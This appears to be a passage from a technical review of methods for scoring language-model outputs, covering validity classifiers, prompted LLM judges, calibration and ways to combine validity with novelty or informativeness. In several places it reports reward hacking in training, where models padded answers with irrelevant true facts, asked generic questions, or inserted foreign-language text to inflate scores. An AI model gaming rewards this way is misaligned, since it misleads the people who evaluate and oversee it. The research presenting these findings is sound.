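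More edited data helped only up to a point. Models trained on edited copies of the task's own data scored 17.4 with 100 examples, 36.4 with 1,000, 38.0 with 10,000 and 29.4 with 100,000. Training was also unstable, and some runs produced a model that gave every conclusion the same label. The researchers therefore trained each version 12 times and kept the run that did best on the development set.

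They also tested four of their models on a premise stating that year-round schools are not cost-effective unless they have far more students than a traditional school can hold. All four correctly rejected an unrelated conclusion about offshore drilling, but the one trained without unrelated conclusions labeled it novel. All four accepted "Year-round schools are not cost-effective for large schools", which contradicts the premise, even though the training data for three of them included negated conclusions.

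An edited example can also turn out to be acceptable. *FINER* (2026), which tests whether models notice false details in image descriptions, shows one way to find such cases. The researchers ran a model on the edited descriptions and ranked its errors by confidence. A person checked the errors ten at a time, starting with the most confident, until they reached a batch in which none of the supposedly false details was actually in the image. The researchers treated the errors above that confidence level as probable labelling mistakes and kept the rest as difficult but genuine negatives.

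#### Testing on a different kind of negative

Good results on held-out examples can be misleading if the test negatives come from the same process as the training negatives. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a critic on 10,000 pairs, each with one real piece of reasoning and one generated imitation. A small critic scored well on held-out pairs, but it had learned shortcuts and was useless for improving the generator. The paper concluded that a critic has to be at least as large as the model it judges.

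That conclusion is probably too broad. West and colleagues' critic was much smaller than the GPT-3 model that wrote the statements, and human raters confirmed that its selections were better. The two critics were also used differently, since GPT-3 was not learning to fool West and colleagues' critic. But a shortcut that works on both the training and test data can inflate any test score. One precaution is to leave one kind of negative out of training, such as pairs with similar inputs, and use it only for testing.

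### How many labels are enough

A few thousand labels can make a useful filter. In West and colleagues' smaller experiment, each critic had only 1,400 training examples. Keeping the half of each source's statements that the critic scored highest raised acceptance from 65% to 85% for T5-11B, from 72% to 88% for GPT-J and from 79% to 91% for GPT-3. Acceptance rose less for statements written by people, from 84% to 89%. Each test set had only 300 statements, so results for the strictest thresholds are unreliable. For example, the 100% acceptance for the top tenth of GPT-3's statements is based on only 30 statements.

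*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on a few examples is unstable, and that results for small training sets look too good when researchers also used a large labelled development set. Development labels cost money too, so they belong in the total labelling cost. The paper also notes that, with enough labels, fine-tuned classifiers tend to beat larger language models that are only prompted.

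That advantage is no longer certain for a given task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested Jev, a ready-made decision model, without task-specific training, on tasks from 24 published papers. Jev matched the papers' own methods on some test sets and fell short on others, including all five with more than 300 possible labels. The researchers could not predict from a task's description whether Jev would suit it, so anyone hoping to avoid training a classifier still needs a set of human labels to test the alternative.

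## Using a prompted language model to judge validity

Instead of training a classifier, a researcher can prompt a general language model to apply the labelling rule. A model used this way is called a prompted judge. The prompt contains the input, the output and a rubric, which is the labelling rule written as instructions. In the fire example, the rubric would define a circumstance as valid if it changes how acceptable the action is, and would limit the answer to one word, "valid" or "invalid".

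A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt includes some, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason before it answers. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on 46 tasks that involve analysing or writing arguments. On the nine tasks about argument quality, GPT-4.1 had an average F1 of 44.0 with no examples, 47.7 with four examples and 43.6 when told to think step by step.

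Asking the model for reasoning can also leave the researcher without a label. On the argument reasoning tasks, Qwen3-32B failed to finish its chain of thought in 78% of cases. Counting these cases as invalid would lower the measured validity rate, and dropping them would leave an unrepresentative sample, so it is best to report how many there were.

A classifier produces a score that can be compared with a threshold, whereas a judge normally answers in words. If the model's probabilities are available, they can be turned into a score. For rubric $r$, input $x$ and output $y$,

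$$s(x,y)=\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid r,x,y)}{P(\text{valid}\mid r,x,y)+P(\text{invalid}\mid r,x,y)}.$$

If the model gives "valid" a probability of 0.6 and "invalid" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Many providers do not reveal these probabilities, and older models were bad at giving a numerical rating instead. *ArgInstruct* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on tasks that ask for a numerical rating of an argument. All seven had larger average errors than a rule that gives every item the mean rating. The most accurate, GPT-4o-mini, had errors about 50% larger than that rule's, which was slightly worse than random guessing. It was clearly better than chance at choosing between labels, with an F1 of 59 compared with 34 for random answers. Most of the seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may rate arguments more accurately, but a yes-or-no question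 is the safer starting point.

### Practical differences

| | Validity classifier | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | For training, development and testing | For development and testing |
| Cost | Mostly before use | Mostly per output |
| Stability | Fixed once trained | Can change when the provider updates the model |
| Changing the rule | Relabel and retrain | Rewrite the prompt and retest |
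| Calibration | Continuous score, to be checked against labels | Label or rough score, to be checked against labels |

Whether a prompted judge or a trained classifier is cheaper depends mainly on the number of outputs. West and colleagues paid at most $1,360 for their 8,000 training labels. If each call to a judge cost a tenth of a cent more than running a small classifier, the judge would be cheaper up to about 1.4 million outputs. It would cost an extra $1 for a test of 1,000 outputs, but an extra $6,500 for the 6.5 million statements that West and colleagues wanted to screen.

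Stability matters most when researchers compare results over time. If a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the pass rate can rise even though the outputs are no better. Ajjour and colleagues chose not to use language models as judges in their benchmark, partly because the judges may soon be outdated. They also saw a conflict in using one language model to compare others. Storing an open-weight model locally prevents unannounced changes. With a hosted model, researchers can record the exact version and, when it changes, run the old outputs through the new judge.

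Adding "repeating the action does not count" to a judge's rubric takes a minute, but the model may not follow the new wording, as happened in a test on research proposals described below. A classifier's rule can't be edited this way because the classifier learned it from thousands of examples.

### Results on the same labels

The most direct comparison on validity labels dates from the 2022 shared task, where prompted GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa on validity but was well behind it on novelty. GPT-3 was far larger, so the result is more useful for choosing between these two models than for comparing prompting with fine-tuning.

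Later tests on related tasks have mostly favoured training. Stahl and colleagues built a general model for argument tasks by fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on a broad mixture of tasks that included the shared task's validity and novelty labels. They compared it with the best published system for each of six tasks. The specialised systems scored higher on all six, but by very different margins. Their F1 score was 75 against the general model's 74 for detecting inappropriate arguments, which the general model had trained on, and 84 against 47 for identifying how parts of an argument relate, which it had not.

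Ajjour and colleagues ran a more even comparison in 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on up to 3,000 examples of a task and tested them on the same items as GPT-4.1, which had no training on the task. They also trained each open model on every task in the benchmark except the one used for testing. Three of the test tasks involve choosing a label. They are judging how similar two arguments are, rating an argument's quality as low, medium or high, and detecting attacks on a person instead of a position.

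| Task | GPT-4.1, prompted (F1) | Best model trained on the task (F1) | Models ahead of GPT-4.1 when trained on the task | Models ahead when trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 44.1 | 63.6 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Quality | 50.4 | 56.2 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Personal attacks | 86.7 | 91.2 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Training on the right labels usually helped, though less than the best scores suggest. On similarity, one of the eight trained models scored 63.6, but the other seven scored between 44.5 and 49.1, only slightly above GPT-4.1. On quality, three of the eight did worse than GPT-4.1.

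In the last column, models that had trained only on other tasks lost most of their advantage. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 48.3 to 20.7 on similarity, less than half of GPT-4.1's score. A classifier trained under one labelling rule may therefore be a poor choice for another, even when both concern arguments. When the rule changes, a prompted judge is a reasonable first choice, at least until new labels are available.

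None of the three tasks involves judging whether an output is an acceptable answer to its input. GPT-4.1 is also a 2025 model that does not reason at length before answering, and stronger judges have appeared since.

### Finding text that does not fit

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce the professional writers' judgements of fiction, and found that prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Each model read a whole passage and listed every expression it considered novel. In a separate task, which is closer to judging validity, it listed every expression that did not make sense or flow naturally in context.

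The researchers prompted GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. The zero-shot prompt closely followed the writers' own instructions, and the few-shot version added about 15 examples from three passages. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models on 60% of the data. An expression on a model's list counted as correct if it closely matched one that any writer had marked.

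| Method | Novel expressions (F1) | Expressions that do not fit (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 with examples | 41.3 | 13.5 |

The other prompted models did about as well as GPT-5, and the added examples made little difference. Every fine-tuned model did worse than the large prompted ones. One likely reason is that they had little training data, since 60% of this dataset is only about 60 passages, whereas the argument models had up to 3,000 examples per task.

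GPT-5 did much better than chance at finding expressions that did not fit, but it still did poorly. If its precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 13.5 would mean that writers had marked only about one in seven of the expressions it listed, and that it found only about one in seven of the expressions they had marked. A filter with those error rates would remove mostly acceptable text and miss most of the faults.

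Disagreement among the writers doesn't explain why the models scored three times as high on novel expressions as on expressions that did not fit. Writers judged that an expression did not fit in about 8% of the 8,618 ratings. These ratings were spread over 722 expressions, most of which were rejected by only one writer. A perfect score was therefore unrealistic, since it would require predicting each writer's personal opinion. But most of the novel expressions were also marked as novel by only one writer.

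The models also had to search about 400 words for an unknown number of faults. Judging one short output against its input is easier because the prompt already identifies the text to judge. So the study is better evidence about judges that review long answers than about judges that label a single conclusion or circumstance.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5's lists predicted which of two passages people preferred. They divided the number of expressions on each list by the length of the passage, so that longer passages would not automatically have more. When expert writers chose, a one-standard-deviation lead in novel expressions multiplied a passage's odds of winning by 1.88, but the number of faults made no detectable difference. When Chatbot Arena users chose between passages from a different set, a one-standard-deviation lead in faults multiplied the odds by 0.77. A judge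 that agrees with crowdworkers therefore will not necessarily agree with specialists.

### Research proposals as a hard case

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which people themselves find difficult. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

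The initial scores were close to useless as labels, because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only the revised scores that a researcher was strongly confident in. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the researchers looked for cases where people agree because the right answer is otherwise unclear. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Human experts have an estimated accuracy of 77% on these pairs.

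The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the expert's preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. All the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of ability, because a judge guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% on this many pairs 95% of the time. The best of 19 such judges, guessing independently, would score about 60% on average.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most, and it improved by the same amount when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

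The prompts caused some of the errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders. Labelled examples helped only some models. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts in their written justifications, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

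A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the commenter noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time and resources might raise both figures and change some of the labels.

#### Why this does not settle relevance

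A proposal can be entirely relevant and still be a poor use of four months. The models had to weigh importance, feasibility and originality, which is much harder than checking whether a proposal addresses the question. People also rarely disagreed about relevance. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 5% of the disagreements to uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different views about what makes a proposal valuable.

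The models gave too much weight to relevance. The rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but when both proposals answered the same question, this still seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. This tendency could help in a validity test, where the judge is supposed to check the output against the input.

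Evidence on plain relevance is more encouraging. When Krishnappa and colleagues shuffled answers between AskReddit questions, their three model judges rated the mismatched answers far lower than the real ones. A judge of that quality should easily reject the committee and its shipping invoices as a circumstance for setting a fire. Random mismatches are easier to detect than unsupported claims that stay on topic, though. To reject "The mayor closed the bridge to punish the shopkeepers", the judge must detect that nothing in the news supports the claim, and neither experiment measures that ability.

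### Testing a judge with human labels

A prompted judge needs no training labels, but checking whether it applies the rule as people do requires human labels. The researcher should draw a random sample of the outputs to be judged and have several people label each one. Examples used to write or improve the prompt can't also serve as test data, because the prompt may have been adjusted to fit them.

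A judge's overall accuracy can hide its failure to reject invalid outputs. If people reject 80 of 400 sampled outputs, a judge that calls every output valid is right 80% of the time but useless as a filter. Ajjour and colleagues found a similar bias in Mistral-22B, which tended toward positive labels, especially when ranking arguments. It is therefore better to report separate error rates for the outputs that people accepted and those they rejected.

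Estimating those separate rates takes a larger sample than estimating overall accuracy. If the judge wrongly passes 16 of the 80 rejected outputs, its error rate on invalid text is 20%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. An overall accuracy of 85% on all 400 outputs would have a margin of only 3.5 points.

The labelled sample can also calibrate the judge's scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, people accept 90% of the outputs that score 0.9. If they accept fewer, the researcher can fit a correction that converts a score $s$ into an estimated probability of acceptance $p$:

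$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

When $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the score does not change. With $a=-1$ and $b=0.8$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.68. The same method works for a trained classifier. For either one, the fitted values may become inaccurate when a different model writes the outputs. Changing the judge's model version or even rewording its rubric can also make them inaccurate, so the researcher should keep the labelled sample and rerun the judge on it after every such change.

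## How to combine validity and informativeness in one result

Trained classifiers and prompted judges both give each output a validity score $v$, which must be combined with a measure of informativeness, such as the number of new words $C$ or the share of new words $s$. Researchers do this in several ways.

| Method | Formula | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Pass rate, and mean $C$ of the outputs that pass | Comparing models |
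| Validity gate | $C$ if $v\ge t$, otherwise 0 | Filtering a dataset |
| Product | $C\times v$ or $s\times v$ | Ranking outputs with well-calibrated validity scores |
| Harmonic mean | $2sv/(s+v)$ | One score per output, with both parts between 0 and 1 |
| Distinct valid outputs | Number of different valid outputs, divided by the number sampled | Several answers to one input |

In the fire example, suppose the classifier gives the paraphrase a validity score of 0.30, the BBQ 0.95, the dry grass 0.90 and the committee 0.05. The table shows the results of applying four of the formulas to the earlier word counts, with a plain average for comparison.

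| Candidate | Gate at 0.8 | $C\times v$ | $s\times v$ | Average of $s$ and $v$ | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighting a fire | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| at a BBQ | 2 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| in a field of dry grass | 5 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| while the committee reviewed quarterly shipping invoices | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The dry grass now ranks first in every column, and the committee, which ranked first on raw counts, is far behind. The plain average is the weakest of the five because the committee's perfect novelty score still raises its average above half the maximum.

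### Two numbers or a gate

A gate is easy to explain, and length doesn't help irrelevant text pass it, but its sharp cut-off is a weakness. At a threshold of 0.8 both good circumstances pass, but at 0.96, which Rao and colleagues used for their released dataset, all four candidates score zero. Above the threshold, validity no longer affects the score, so an output with a validity of 0.81 and six new words outscores one with a validity of 0.99 and five new words.

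The average gated score over $N$ outputs is the product of two simpler figures, the pass rate $P$ and the mean number of new words among the outputs that pass:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,v_i\ge t} C_i=P\times\bar C_{\text{pass}}.$$

A model that passes 90% of the time with two new words per passing output gets a combined score of 1.8, the same as a model that passes 45% of the time with four. Someone writing a chatbot would want the first model, and someone who plans to filter the outputs might want the second, so it is better to report both the pass rate and the number of new words per passing output. *GENIE* similarly criticizes existing measures of novelty, diversity and creativity because most produce one number and leave it unclear what aspect of novelty they measure.

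*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures diversity by sampling 16 outputs per prompt and computing the average distance in meaning among all of them, then among only the correct ones. Researchers can then tell whether a model's answers became more alike because it stopped making varied mistakes or because its correct answers converged.

### Multiplying

If the validity scores are calibrated, $C\times v$ is the average credit an output would get if people judged its validity and invalid outputs got zero. An output with five new words and a validity score of 0.90 therefore gets 4.5.

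Because $C$ has no upper limit, a large enough $C$ can make up for a low validity. An irrelevant text with 100 new words and a validity of 0.05 scores 5.0, which is higher than the dry grass, and so would any text at that validity with more than 90 new words. The score is correct as an average, since one such text in 20 would be acceptable and would add 100 new words. But 100 new words are rarely worth 20 times as much as five, and the score depends on the least reliable part of the classifier's scale. If the true chance of acceptance were 0.001, the score should be 0.1, and telling 0.001 from 0.05 takes a large labelled sample of text that hardly anyone would accept.

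Multiplying validity $v$ by the share of new words $s$ removes the problem, because $s\times v$ can never exceed $v$. But it also removes any credit for saying more, so "Accidentally", with a share of 100% and a validity of, say, 0.95, would score higher than the dry grass text. A compromise is to cap the count of new words, for example at ten, and divide it by the cap. The long irrelevant text then scores 0.05 and the dry grass text 0.45.

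*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared multiplying and adding quality and diversity scores to produce a training reward. An answer's diversity score was the share of the other answers to the same prompt that a classifier judged different in meaning. Multiplying gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 55.2% and 5.49 distinct answers per prompt on a diversity benchmark, against 53.2% and 5.23 for adding. On two other sets of prompts, adding did slightly better, by less than the margin of error. This is thin evidence for multiplying, but multiplying also has the practical advantage of not requiring both scores to be on a common scale, a step the researchers needed before adding them.

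### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of two scores is at most twice the lower one, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. The committee's novelty score is already perfect, so rewording can't raise its harmonic mean above 0.10 unless its validity score rises.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines corpus novelty and quality by taking their harmonic mean for each output. Open models from the OLMo and Pythia families completed children's stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with unusual uses of everyday objects. The researchers computed each output's corpus novelty, which they call originality, and had GPT-4o rate its quality from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. They then averaged the harmonic means over 250 prompts per task.

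They also varied the sampling temperature; higher values make a model choose unlikely words more often. These are the results for OLMo-7B's stories, with n-grams of length five.

| Temperature | Quality | Originality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

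Tuning for originality alone would lead to a temperature of 2, where the stories were by far the worst. The combined score for stories peaked at 1. For poetry it peaked at 1.5, and for the practical problems it was highest at 0.75 and 1, with almost no difference between them. However, with n-grams of length four, originality dipped slightly at low temperatures on two tasks, and the combined score for poetry was still rising at a temperature of 2.

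Taking the harmonic mean of quality and originality for each output before averaging can give a much lower score than averaging first. At a temperature of 1, OLMo-7B's poetry averaged 0.39 for quality and 0.41 for originality. The harmonic mean of those two averages is 0.40, but the average of the separate harmonic means was only 0.26, because the good lines were often not the original ones. In the extreme case, half of a model's outputs are perfect copies and the other half are original nonsense. Both averages are then 0.5, and so is their harmonic mean, even though no output is both good and original.

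The combined score also does not show where an improvement came from. On the stories, OLMo-7B beat the smaller OLMo-1B through quality, which rose from 0.61 to 0.77 while originality stayed between 0.37 and 0.38. On poetry, further training to follow instructions raised both quality (from 0.39 to 0.62) and originality (from 0.41 to 0.71).

All of this depends on the quality ratings, which Padmakumar and colleagues checked on 50 outputs per task, each rated by two computer science PhD students. The judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.53 for stories, 0.61 for poetry and 0.62 for practical problems, while the two students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.78. With only 50 outputs, the true correlation for stories could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the scoring in this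 check. A judge this accurate can probably detect the collapse in quality at a temperature of 2, but not determine whether 1 or 1.5 is better for stories.

Quality also isn't quite the same as validity. The story rubric awards separate points for relevance, coherence, plot, grammar and a proper ending. A well-written but irrelevant continuation could earn the grammar point and perhaps the coherence point, and the harmonic mean would then give it credit. If the validity score instead falls close to zero for irrelevant text, the combined score is much less likely to reward it.

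### Adding the scores in a training reward

Qi, Zhang and Manning (2020) gave an early example of a learned check on informativeness in *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused*. They trained a model to ask questions about a Wikipedia passage that only the other speaker could see. A second model answered each question from the passage. They measured the question's informativeness by the token novelty of that answer, which was one minus the largest share of its words that any single earlier answer already covered.

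Qi and colleagues saw that a model could exploit this by asking "What else?", which almost always brings out something new. A question could also bring out new facts by abruptly changing the subject. So they trained a classifier to estimate how specific a question was to the conversation, without collecting any human judgements. The positive example was the question that a person had actually asked next. The negatives were questions that occurred more than once in the training data and randomly chosen other questions from the same conversation. With equal numbers of the three types, the classifier's F1 score was about 75%, compared with 50% for calling every question the true next one. The reward gave informativeness $I$ and specificity $S$ equal weight:

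$$R=0.5\,I+0.5\,S.$$

The paper doesn't report a model trained without the specificity term, so its warning about "What else?" isn't backed by an experiment. The sum also only partly protects against generic questions. A generic question with an informativeness of 1 and a specificity of 0.1 gets 0.55, the same as a question that scores 0.55 on both. Multiplying the two scores would give the generic question 0.10 and the other 0.30.

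Two PhD students ranked the questions for 200 points in the test conversations. They preferred the trained model's question to that of the model before this training in 29% of comparisons, preferred the earlier model's question in 18.5%, and ranked the two equally in the rest. The trained model's questions averaged 0.835 on the learned specificity score, slightly above the 0.821 for human questions. But the students found the human question more specific in 56% of comparisons and the model's in only 15%. Some of the model's questions were still too generic, and others made no sense, such as "What did he do after his death?"

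The automatic labels may be part of the cause, since some of the negatives were probably reasonable next questions too. A classifier trained this way learns to recognise typical next questions, so it can mark an unusual but sensible one as irrelevant.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did run the comparison with and without a relevance term, on long factual answers. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which a web search supports $F$, their reward is

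$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu J.$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, so it checks relevance and general quality. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights on the terms and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models with the original.

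| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

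Without the relevance term, the model that looked best on facts ranked last in GPT-4o's judgments. It had padded its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law, all of which would pass a filter that checks only truth.

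The last two rows show how much the weights matter in a sum. If we ignore accuracy, an answer that loses the judge's approval can make up the lost reward by including about $e^{\mu/\lambda}$ times as many supported claims. That factor is about 22,000 with the smaller weight on detail, which is impossible in practice, but only 2.7 with the larger weight, which a model can easily achieve. The study had no human raters, so "less relevant" here is based on GPT-4o's preferences and the researchers' own reading of the answers.

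### Counting distinct valid outputs

When a person wants a range of ideas, the new words in each output matter less than how many usable ideas the whole set contains. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, sample $K$ outputs for the same prompt, discard the invalid ones, count how many different meanings remain and divide by $K$:

$$D=\frac{\text{number of different meanings among valid outputs}}{K}.$$

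Suppose a model produces ten circumstances for the fire. Three are invalid, four describe a BBQ in different words, and the other three each describe a different idea. The valid outputs contain four distinct ideas out of ten outputs, so $D$ is 0.4. Ten different but irrelevant sentences would score zero because none of them is valid.

The researchers tested this mainly on computer programs, which can be checked without a judge. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same outputs. The researchers compared Llama models from 2023 and 2024 before and after training on human preferences. The preference-trained models were much less diverse than the base models when diversity was measured by distance between embeddings (Cohen's d = −2.29). They were more diverse when validity was also counted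 (d = 1.29), because far more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more repeats than models trained only on example answers.

Dividing by $K$ is important because dividing by the number of valid outputs would make a model look less diverse when more of its outputs are valid. For example, if a model draws from ten equally likely ideas, four valid outputs contain 3.4 different ideas on average, or 86% of the number of outputs, while 16 contain 8.1, or 51%. Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing outputs in pairs, since two random outputs have a 90% chance of differing whether there are four valid outputs or 16.

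Their strict rule for pairs has an odd consequence, though. It counts a pair as different unless both outputs are invalid or both are valid with the same meaning, so a valid and an invalid output count as different. If all 32 outputs are valid and identical, the score is zero. If 16 of them break, it rises to 0.52. Their softer version, which they used for stories, doesn't have this fault because it multiplies by the validity of both outputs:

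$$d(y,y')=v(y)\,v(y')\,\big(1-\text{sim}(y,y')\big).$$

*NoveltyBench* (2025) weights answers by the order in which a user would see them. An answer earns its quality score, from 1 to 10, only if it differs in meaning from all earlier ones, and each position counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10. Ten different answers of the lowest quality score 1, because the quality scale starts at 1. Where irrelevant answers are a risk, it would be better to score them zero.

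### Scoring by segment

All the methods so far give a whole output one validity score, so adding irrelevant text to a valid output can raise its overall score. Appending the irrelevant clause to the best circumstance gives "in a field of dry grass while the committee reviewed quarterly shipping invoices", which has 12 new words out of 13. The dry grass still makes the fire less acceptable, so a classifier could reasonably leave the validity score at 0.90. Every score in the earlier table then rises: the gated count from 5 to 12, the product from 4.5 to 10.8 and the harmonic mean from 0.87 to 0.91.

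A classifier that detected the padding could prevent this, but how low its validity score would need to be depends on the formula. The harmonic mean would drop below its original value once validity fell under about 0.81, while the product of count and validity would do so only once validity fell below 0.375.

Li and colleagues saw this kind of padding in training. In one experiment on competition maths, they multiplied the correctness of the final answer by the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other solution to the same problem. The models often raised this share by adding text in another language or remarks about the problem's difficulty. The correctness check covered only the final answer, so it did not penalise the added text. Average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness alone and 26.9% when the diversity score was based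 on meaning instead of word sequences.

The remedy is to split the output into segments and score each one. Let segment $k$ have $C_k$ new words and validity $v_k$. Simply adding up $C_k v_k$ still leaves a small reward for padding, since the invoices add 0.35 to the dry grass's 4.5. Dividing by the total length turns that into a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_k C_k v_k.$$

The dry grass alone scores $4.5/6=0.75$, and the padded version scores $4.85/13=0.37$.

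Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a training reward for long answers on this idea in *Eat Your Precision*. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. The usual reward is the weighted share of points covered, which they call recall. They add a measure of precision in four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns where necessary, so that each sentence makes sense alone.
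2. It matches sentences to rubric points. Each point has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the language model sets for that answer.
4. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

The combined reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. On medical questions, a small Qwen model trained on recall alone wrote answers almost four times as long as before, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's answers only 3% of the time. With the combined reward, answers were about 45% longer than the original ones, and GPT-5.4 preferred them 68% of the time. Recall was slightly lower, at 32.5% compared with 35.7%.

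Checking each sentence seems to have been essential. When the researchers added two requirements to the rubric, that the whole answer be necessary and correct, the win rate was still only 4%. Asking a judge the same two questions about each sentence raised it to 44%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because two extra items carry little weight in a long rubric. Using the harmonic mean of precision and recall also made a difference. When the researchers trained on a simple average instead, recall fell sharply to 26.2%, while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

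Scoring segments takes more judgements than scoring a whole answer, and those judgements are harder. The grader's judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. The method also counts useful content as unnecessary if the rubric's writers did not foresee it, which is a serious drawback in open-ended tasks.

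Segments can also change one another's meaning. A model asked for a circumstance that makes setting a fire more acceptable might write "at a BBQ, during a ban on all outdoor fires". "At a BBQ" is a good answer alone, but the complete output is not. To handle this, a researcher can first apply a validity gate to the complete output, then credit only the segments that contribute to it.

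## When a validity classifier disagrees with people

Every combined score depends on the classifier's validity scores. These are least reliable when an output is unlike the classifier's training examples, and when researchers have already used the same classifier to choose the outputs or to train the model that generates them.

### Unfamiliar content

A classifier can look accurate because its test set mostly repeats its training data. Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, studied this with classifiers that judge commonsense facts such as (pen, UsedFor, writing). They trained each classifier on 100,000 facts from ConceptNet, a public database, and on false facts, which they made by swapping one part of a true fact for a part of another. They then measured how far each test fact $a$ lay from its nearest training fact $b$:

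$$d(a,b)=\lVert h_a-h_b\rVert+\lVert t_a-t_b\rVert.$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the average word embeddings of a fact's first and last parts. The table gives F1 scores for the test facts, sorted into thirds by this distance.

| Classifier | Nearest third | Middle third | Farthest third | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.950 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.892 |
| Factorized | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.890 |
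| Prototypical | 0.911 | 0.839 | 0.574 | 0.794 |

The neural network and the factorized model score equally well overall but are ten points apart on the farthest third. The prototypical model checks whether each part suits the relation, but never compares the two parts. It could learn that objects are often used for writing, but not that a pen is one of them. It still scored 0.911 on the nearest third, so a test full of familiar items is a poor measure of whether a classifier can detect irrelevance.

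Some of the decline may come from how F1 is calculated, since it depends on the share of true facts as well as the classifier's error rates. A randomly altered fact is probably farther from the training data than a true one, so the farthest third may contain fewer true facts. A classifier that accepts 90% of true facts and 10% of false ones has an F1 of 0.92 when two thirds of the facts are true, but 0.82 when a quarter are.

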